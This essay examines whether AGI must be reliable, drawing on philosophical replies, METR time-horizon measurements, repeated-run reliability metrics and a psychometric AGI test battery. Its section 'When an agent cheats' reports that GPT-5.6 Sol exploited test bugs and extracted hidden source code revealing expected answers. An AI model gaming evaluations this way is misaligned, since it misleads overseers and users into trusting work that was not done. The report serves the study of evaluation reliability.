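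A different cause doesn't by itself make an error worse. If a person and a program give the same wrong year for a battle, the reader is equally misinformed. The cause matters when it makes errors harder to predict. Another commenter on Daily Nous says a philosophy professor can say roughly which parts of the subject she knows less well, and he bets that she would make more and worse errors there. But he considers a language model's errors completely unpredictable. He offers no data, but researchers can test such a claim by checking whether a model is less accurate when it states less confidence.

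*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus's reply in Nature, describes some evidence for part of this. In a 2025 experiment by Loru and colleagues, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often gave the same final ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. The experiment tested only one kind of judgment, and newer models may do better. But if the pattern is common, a user can't rely on a model to signal uncertainty the way the professor would.

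Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also argue that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the original definitions required robustness, and cite Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence as an example. But that measure is a weighted average, in which strengths can offset weaknesses, so it supports their demand for breadth better than their demand for resistance to systematic failure.

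The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, disputes Chen and colleagues' appeal to fairness in premise 4. They say that people infer intelligence in each other from behaviour and should do the same with machines. Maudlin replies that the inference also depends on what else one knows about the person or machine. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree, but she would be right to look more closely if she knew that many people were making convincing imitations.

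Maudlin's point is compatible with Turing's plea for fair play, because one can require the same ability of people and machines but ask for more evidence that a machine has it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig come close to saying this. They note that when a person passes a well-designed law exam, we assume she can also handle related questions, but that developers often tune a model narrowly to the exam's question types. The same mark is therefore weaker evidence of the model's ability. Testing the model further with unfamiliar questions would not be a double standard if the aim is to find out whether it can do what the person can do.

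### Five possible requirements

"AGI must be reliable" could mean at least five things:

- The system makes no errors.
- Its average error rate is no worse than people's.
- It is no worse than people on each task that they find easy.
- It knows when it is unsure.
- It notices and repairs its errors.

One way to test a requirement for general intelligence is to apply it to cases most people already agree on. Ordinary adults should meet every requirement, and a pocket calculator should fail at least one. People with memory disorders are a harder case. People with Korsakoff's syndrome have great difficulty forming new memories, and some also confabulate, filling the gaps with false memories they sincerely believe.

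| Requirement | Ordinary adults | People with Korsakoff's syndrome | A calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Fail | Fail | Passes, but only at arithmetic |
| Average error rate no worse than people's | About half pass | Depends on the mix of tasks | Passes at arithmetic, fails overall |
| No worse on each easy task | Mostly pass, often with an exception or two | Fail at recalling recent events | Fails at almost everything |
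| Knowing when one is unsure | Pass in part | Fail when they confabulate | Has no doubts to report |
| Noticing and repairing errors | Often pass | Often fail | Fails |

Chen and colleagues are right to reject the requirement that AGI make no errors, because every human would fail it and a calculator would meet it within its single task. Few of their critics defend the requirement, and even Marcus demands perfection only for particular jobs such as arithmetic.

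Whether a machine has a lower average error rate than people can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose people make errors on 20% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, while a machine makes errors on 2% of the hard tasks and 30% of the easy ones. If nine tasks out of ten are hard, the machine's error rate is 4.8% and people's is 18.1%. If nine out of ten are easy, as they may be in an ordinary working day, the machine's error rate is 27.2% and people's is 2.9%. Anyone who sets a requirement based on average error rates therefore has to say how often each task comes up.

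Checking each easy task separately avoids this problem, and it is close to Legg's test for minimal AGI. It would rule out the bookkeeping software that fails when an invoice runs to a second page. But the requirement needs to allow a machine a few gaps, because many generally intelligent adults can't recognise faces well, tell left from right quickly or see the difference between red and green. The number of gaps allowed is a matter of choice, like the share of failures that Majumdar's evaluator tolerates.

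Requiring a system to know when it is unsure best fits the complaint about errors without warning. Ruth, the bookkeeper who marked her doubtful entries, was no more accurate than Colin but much easier to work with. People meet this requirement only partly, and Chen and colleagues stress that people confidently assert false memories. A machine should therefore have to recognise its own doubts only about as well as people do. The calculator shows that this requirement is not enough on its own. It displays an error message when someone divides by zero and is otherwise right, but it follows a fixed rule and does not estimate its own uncertainty.

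Noticing and repairing errors can make up for a fairly high error rate. If Colin caught and corrected four out of five of his mistakes, 99% of his entries would end up right instead of 95%. His chance of completing all 20 linked entries correctly would rise from about 36% to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This assumes that he is equally good at catching every kind of mistake. If he never notices one kind, jobs with many entries prone to it will still go wrong. A calculator can't repair errors, so if its owner types 12 instead of 21, it adds the wrong number.

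People with Korsakoff's syndrome may fail several of these requirements. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to them because the models may not remember earlier conversations, and he denies that such deficits rule out general intelligence in a person. He seems right about people with the syndrome. A former teacher who has it may still follow an argument, play cards and make good jokes, and it would be strange to say she lacks general intelligence because she can't remember this morning.

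A machine with the same deficits might not be AGI. Most definitions of AGI require a system to do the tasks that people can typically do, and remembering what happened this morning is one of them. The teacher is intelligent but can't do all of these tasks. She may need help with her appointments and money, and she probably couldn't return to her job. *Turing cycles*, a short blog reply to Chen and colleagues, criticises them for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. It describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so AI might have it in one sense and lack it in another. On this view, hallucinations and memory gaps may keep a system from being AGI even if it has general intelligence.

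### When a failure shows a missing ability

Linguists distinguish between competence, which is what a speaker knows about her language, and performance, which is what she says. Noam Chomsky made the distinction standard in the 1960s. A fluent speaker of English might say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" when she is tired. She still knows how verbs agree with their subjects, and would correct the sentence if someone read it back to her. A beginner who says the same thing may not know the rule.

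A machine may fail because it lacks knowledge or because it has trouble expressing what it knows. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a critic describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal quite well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. The critic concludes that text has not taught them what any child learns from experience. Another commenter suspects an engineering problem, because developers often train the image component separately and attach it to the language model afterwards. If such a model could correctly say in words where a possum's ears are, the fault would lie in connecting its knowledge of anatomy to the drawing, not in the knowledge itself.

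All-or-nothing marking can also hide an ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on sums with five-digit numbers. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, small models score nothing and larger models suddenly do well. With easier sums and credit for each correct digit, the improvement is gradual. Suppose a model gets each digit of a six-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right only 1.6% of the time, compared with 53% if it gets each digit right 90% of the time. A score near zero could therefore mean either that the model has no ability to add or that it gets many digits right but rarely the whole answer.

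Success can be just as misleading as failure. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mention a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. This does not imply that the pigeons could reason about people. The same reply cites medical tests in which AI models became unstable after minor changes to the questions, but stayed accurate when important inputs were missing, so their accuracy did not show that they could interpret those inputs.

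If similar outputs can come from different processes, as Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue, a right or wrong answer alone doesn't prove whether a system has an ability. Testing for the ability requires varying the task. If a failure disappears after a small change of wording or a second attempt, it was probably a failure of performance rather than ability. If it persists through every rewording and with extra time, and the system repeats it after someone has explained the mistake, the ability is probably missing.

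But a system's defender could use this distinction to excuse almost any failure by blaming the wording, the time limit or the lack of a notepad. She should therefore say before the test how much help the system may have. Ability also requires some reliability. A philosopher commenting on Leiter Reports describes a skill as a disposition to succeed reliably and intentionally. He contrasts an experienced painter with a child who happens to make the same movements while slapping paint on a canvas. Similarly, a pianist who gets through a sonata once in twenty attempts knows a lot about it but can't yet play it.

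Whether a model fails through ignorance or poor execution matters less to an employer than to a philosopher. If a zoo needs a labelled picture of a possum, a mislabelled one is useless whether the model doesn't know the anatomy or is just bad at placing labels. Definitions of AGI based on what a system can do should count this as a failure in both cases, although knowing the cause may help engineers judge how hard it will be to fix.

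### Why perfect reliability is not enough

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would be perfectly reliable in conversation and yet, he argued, have no intelligence. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It does nothing else, so any intelligence that appears in its answers belongs to the programmers.

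Maudlin uses this lookup table to argue against Chen and colleagues, who start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. He says a large enough table could do any task that involves typing questions and answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. If he is right, an AI system could meet all five requirements for reliability in conversation and still not be intelligent.

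The table would be too large for anyone to build. If a person can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation in which she speaks 27 times has 10⁸¹ possible versions, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't matter to his argument, because he only wants to show that good answers and intelligence are different things. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. But he is assuming that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

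Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would probably call Maudlin's objection "prescriptive", because it requires a system to work in a particular way as well as pass the test. They think passing should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. But a better test wouldn't rule out the lookup table, because Block can always imagine a table that contains the answers to the new test too. So the dispute is about whether "intelligence" describes what a system does or how it does it. Someone who defines AGI purely by capabilities, as Morris and colleagues do, could accept a table that did everything people can do as AGI, even if its method was unintelligent.

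Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, takes the opposite position and applies it to existing models. He argues that engineers already know how language models produce their answers, by statistically optimising the prediction of the next piece of text, and that this explains the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence. On his view, showing that a system was AGI would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it did. Making fewer errors would not help a model pass this test. But it is hard to see how any machine could pass, since a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would seem to put human intelligence in doubt. Engineers can also know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a particular problem, and Leon Bergen,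 one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

For machines that people can actually build, reliability is some evidence of how they work. There are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, and a pocket calculator's memory is far too small to hold all the answers. Since the calculator gets them right, it must be multiplying rather than looking them up. Similarly, if a model reliably answers far more new questions than it could have stored answers for, it must have some more general method. But the calculator's method is general only within arithmetic, so even perfect reliability would not bring it closer to AGI.

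## How reliable AI systems are in repeated and longer tests

A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail at the same problem on the next. Testing it once on each problem measures its accuracy, but not whether it would solve the same problems again. Yet many papers on AI agents (language models that use tools and take many steps on their own) report only the success rate on a first attempt. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), that figure too often comes from a single run.

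### Repeating the same task

Researchers who repeat each task k times can report either pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k tries, or pass^k ("pass hat k"), the share that it solves every time. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) proposed pass^k for a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Pass@k suits a programmer who can automatically check ten attempted programs and keep one that works. Pass^k is better suited to airline service, where an agent doesn't get ten attempts to change a passenger's flight and the next passenger with the same request expects the same service.

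Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving any task, and its attempts are independent. In eight tries, it is almost certain to succeed at least once (pass@8), but its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Another system always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. Both systems have 90% accuracy, but the second always fails at the same task, so its owner will soon learn to give that task to someone else.

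Most real systems fall in between. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows that pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts at a task, equals the accuracy raised to the power k if every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If the chance varies from task to task, pass^k is higher than that. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of the tasks in the τ-bench shop on a single try and 25% on all eight tries. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. Some tasks must therefore have been much easier for GPT-4o than others, but it was still reliable on only about a quarter of them.

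Researchers can estimate both measures from a few runs. If an agent solves a task in four of six runs, 6 of the 15 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 40%. Fourteen pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 93%. *Claw-Eval* (2026) notes that a large gap between the two means an agent can sometimes do a task but can't do it consistently.

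### How METR measures time horizons

Another way to test reliability is to make the tasks longer. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success for each task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

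METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task length doubles. Suppose an agent's odds halve with each doubling, and it has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task, or odds of 1 to 1. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance, so this agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

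The hours measure how long people need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The hours also apply to particular kinds of work, since most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents likewise completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in the company's own research, according to its report *Research acceleration*.

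A 50% horizon could mean that an agent always solves half of the tasks of that length, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on the same task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Agents are therefore more consistent on METR's tasks than their average success rates suggest, partly because they fail some tasks every time.

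Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 now has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

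In November 2026 METR published a new version of its time horizon plot that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. A long time horizon on coding tasks is thus poor evidence of reliability at work that a computer can't grade.

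### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to calculate how reliable an agent is on shorter or longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. If an agent gets through each minute of human work with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability qᵗ. At the 50% horizon, T50, this probability is one half, so q is 0.5^(1/T50). The chance of completing a task of length t is therefore

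S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so T50 is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours has a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is t = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times T50, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times T50. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Its chance of failing in any given minute is only about 1 in 1,400, but over an eight-hour working day this adds up to nearly 30%.

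The table compares this prediction with METR's measurements. The forum user tdo (2025) quotes the figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. METR tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the newer set.

| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
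| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At least 5 h 09 min |

All three models reached 80% success only on tasks much shorter than the constant failure rate predicts. Opus 4.5 had more than twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula implies a factor of about three. The two horizons had nearly the same doubling time, 204 and 207 days, so requiring 80% success moves forecast dates later but barely changes how fast the trend rises.

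### Why success falls faster than the formula predicts

One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for AI. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 50% for tasks of about 4.9 hours. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a single failure rate for all tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes. This agent's 80% horizon is only about 44 minutes, because it often fails at the harder tasks even when they are short. Zhao proves that, for METR's type of curve, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could produce the entire curve if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for all three models in the table.

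The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes in length, then get steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are both near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range. An agent that succeeds on 80% of 27-minute tasks may do only slightly better on five-minute tasks, so a small change in its success rate could change its 80% horizon a lot.

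Ord himself now prefers another explanation. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdraws his assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to his formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which Ord takes to mean that an agent's failure rate falls as it works. With that value, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes, so the measured value for Mythos Preview lies between the predictions of the two formulas. Ord remains puzzled by Opus 4.5, because the large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons suggests a low k, yet its estimated k is about the same as that of other agents.

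Zhao replies that these curves can't establish a falling failure rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. He suggests using repeated runs to test for one. If an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task, since both require two hours without a failure. This holds even if the failure rate differs between tasks. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successes at the one-hour task should be less likely than one success at the two-hour task.

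Zhao found no clear case of a falling failure rate. In METR's older data, all five leading models had two successes more often than a constant rate would predict, which points to a rising rate. The newer data give the same result for most leading models, but for none of them when he uses only tasks that people timed. His analysis assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Without this assumption, the result may only mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Zhao proposes cutting off the same task at several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

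These explanations call for different ways of using an agent. If its failures come from certain hard tasks, users can learn which tasks to do themselves. If its mistakes accumulate as it works, users should divide the work into shorter pieces and check each one.

They also give very different horizons at high reliability. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 50 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's logistic curve, although the two fit the data about equally well. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks were impossible because of test errors, no agent could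 reach 99% at any length.

### Consistency, rewording and confidence

Time horizons combine several kinds of failure into one number. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these failures separately. They borrowed four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. They defined twelve measures across these aspects and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

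The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24. Each agent did every task five times. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice, though results can still vary because of small rounding differences on busy servers. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

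Their measure of consistent outcomes gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves it, and averages the scores over all tasks. If an agent attempts a task five times, it scores 1 for succeeding every time or failing every time, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task would score 0.64 over many runs, while one that always solved the same nine tasks in ten and always failed the rest would score 1.

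Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Even the newest models produced inconsistent outcomes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Part of the reason may also be that the measure counts repeated failure as consistency, so a small model that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score on it.

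The agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many had more trouble with reworded requests. A human assistant who can deal with a crashed website would be unlikely to be confused by "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Sensitivity to wording varied greatly between models, and the latest ones were modestly better. The newest models also broke the airline's rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

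The results on confidence are the most relevant to whether a system can tell when it is unsure. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but Rabanser and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. Ruth, the bookkeeper who marked her doubtful entries, marked all ten errors and left 180 of her 190 correct entries unmarked, so if a right entry were paired with a wrong one, she would be more confident about the right one 95% of the time. Colin is equally sure of every entry, so his confidence can't distinguish right entries from wrong ones, however well calibrated it is. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. Users can therefore estimate better than before how many errors to expect, but often can't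 tell which tasks the agent got wrong.

The consistency measure used by Rabanser and colleagues is only partly independent of accuracy, although they treat reliability as a separate property. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81 because it has too few failures to be very inconsistent. Large enough gains in accuracy will therefore ensure high consistency. The researchers also used only one software setup for each test and relied on a language model to judge rule violations, and they acknowledge that two tests cover a small part of what agents do. Their evidence shows that accuracy can rise quickly while other aspects of reliability lag behind, but it doesn't establish how reliable agents are in general.

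### When an agent cheats

How testers define success can change a result more than the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

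| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

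Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a reliability requirement. If a shop owner asks for a stocktake and an assistant copies the totals from last year's sheet, nobody has counted the stock, even if the totals are right. This failure is also worse than an obvious one, because the owner will think the job is done. But the 11.3-hour horizon may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might raise the horizon without making the model more capable.

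### How reliable the people were

METR's human testers were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They also failed at some of the tasks. METR uses only successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes, so a "two-hour task" is one that took the successful people about two hours, which doesn't necessarily mean every professional can do it in that time.

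*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. For example, if two engineers each spend two hours on a task and only one succeeds, METR's method records two hours, although the pair spent four hours to get one success. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how they compare with people today.

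People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, but in a different pattern. Ord reports a k of about 0.37 for METR's testers, compared with about 0.6 for the agents. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of four hours. By these figures, the agent succeeds on 80% of 36-minute tasks, but the person reaches 80% only on tasks of about 11 minutes. On a 24-hour task, the person has a 26% chance of success and the agent 13%. So on METR's short tasks, people were not more reliable than an agent with the same 50% horizon.

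The testers were new to the tasks and were told to finish as quickly as possible, so their results don't show that professionals fail at a fifth of their 11-minute jobs. METR compares the testers to new employees or freelancers, not to people who already know the project. Zhao's point about mixtures also applies to people, since the testers and the tasks differed in ways that human time doesn't capture. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also criticises the sample of testers as extremely small and biased.

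METR also cannot easily measure pass^k for people, because an engineer who has found a bug once will find it immediately the next time, whereas a model starts each run with no memory of the last. Researchers could give the engineer six similar tasks instead, but that would also measure how well she handles variation.

### How much testing a reliability requirement needs

It takes much less testing to show that a system is unreliable than to show that it is reliable. An agent that solves a task only twice in six runs is plainly unreliable at it, but an agent that fails one time in ten will still succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 consecutive successes, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. Five or six runs per task can reveal an agent that succeeds about half the time, but they will usually miss rare mistakes.

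The same arithmetic applies to Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, in which a system tries thousands of ordinary tasks and a single failure disqualifies it. A system or a careful person with a 99.9% success rate on each of 3,000 tasks would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a mistake. To avoid disqualifying systems for occasional slips that people also make, Legg would have to repeat any task a system failed and compare the system's failure rate with people's.

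Existing tests cover some of the proposed requirements for AGI better than others. Measures of calibration and discrimination directly test whether a system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Long tasks indirectly test whether it can correct its mistakes, because an agent that can't is unlikely to finish many of these tasks. Kwa and colleagues read records of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted better after a mistake, while older ones often repeated the same unsuccessful action. But they also found that agents struggled when a task gave no feedback on their progress. Few of METR's tasks heavily penalize a single mistake.

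The requirement that a system do no worse than people on each task they find easy is harder to check with these results. METR's short, easy tasks cover only software work, and Rabanser and colleagues compared models with each other, not with people. To test this requirement, researchers would have to collect many tasks that people almost never get wrong, measure how often people fail at them, and run the system hundreds of times on each task.

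Testing cannot determine whether a success rate of 80%, 99% or any other figure is high enough. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the answer should depend on how much an agent does without supervision. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. By that reasoning, OpenAI's Charter implies a demanding standard of reliability when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, although it doesn't mention one. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so an agent could reach one of their levels of AGI while still needing someone to check its work.

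## Test batteries that give a score for general intelligence

A system that completed every software task without a mistake might still be unable to follow a film or remember a name the next day. Researchers who want to measure generality therefore give a system many kinds of test and combine the scores. The result can depend as much on which tests they choose and how they combine the scores as on the system's answers.

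### A battery modelled on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Marcus, who had long argued that AGI must be reliable. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory in the middle, and narrow abilities such as repeating a list of digits at the bottom.

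Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and divided the points among narrower tests.

| Domain | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer questions on science, history and everyday life | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
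| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern; plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise objects; rotate shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
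| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

For some tests, Hendrycks and colleagues set a pass mark on an existing benchmark. Full marks in geometry, for example, require more than 95% on a set of competition problems. Other tests compare the system with people. In Raven's matrices, which involve finding the shape that completes a pattern, a system gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. To test memory storage, an examiner gives the system something to remember, such as a 3,000-word story, and asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Many tests consist only of a description and some examples, so the examiner must judge whether the system can do the task. Hendrycks and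 colleagues accept that different examiners may reach different totals.

The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Nine people in ten would lose points on Raven's matrices, and many educated professionals, such as lawyers, have forgotten how to integrate. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, rather than someone with a degree. They report no human scores for the whole battery, so it is unclear what a typical graduate would score.

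GPT-5 is also an old model by now, but nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the group, and Laura Hiscott argue that business-as-usual research and engineering will close most of the remaining gap. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

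### Where the battery counts errors

Hallucination accounts for four of the 100 points. To earn them, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the Internet. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The pass mark limits false answers but sets no minimum number of correct ones, so a system can do well by declining to answer when it is unsure. This test is the closest the battery comes to requiring that AGI detect when it is unsure.

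The hallucination test is worth four points out of 100, and whether they matter depends on the threshold for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues equate AGI with a score of 100%, so a system that hallucinates too often can't be AGI, whatever else it can do. If the threshold were 95%, as in Khoja's forecast, a system could score zero on the hallucination test and still pass with 96%, given full marks on everything else.

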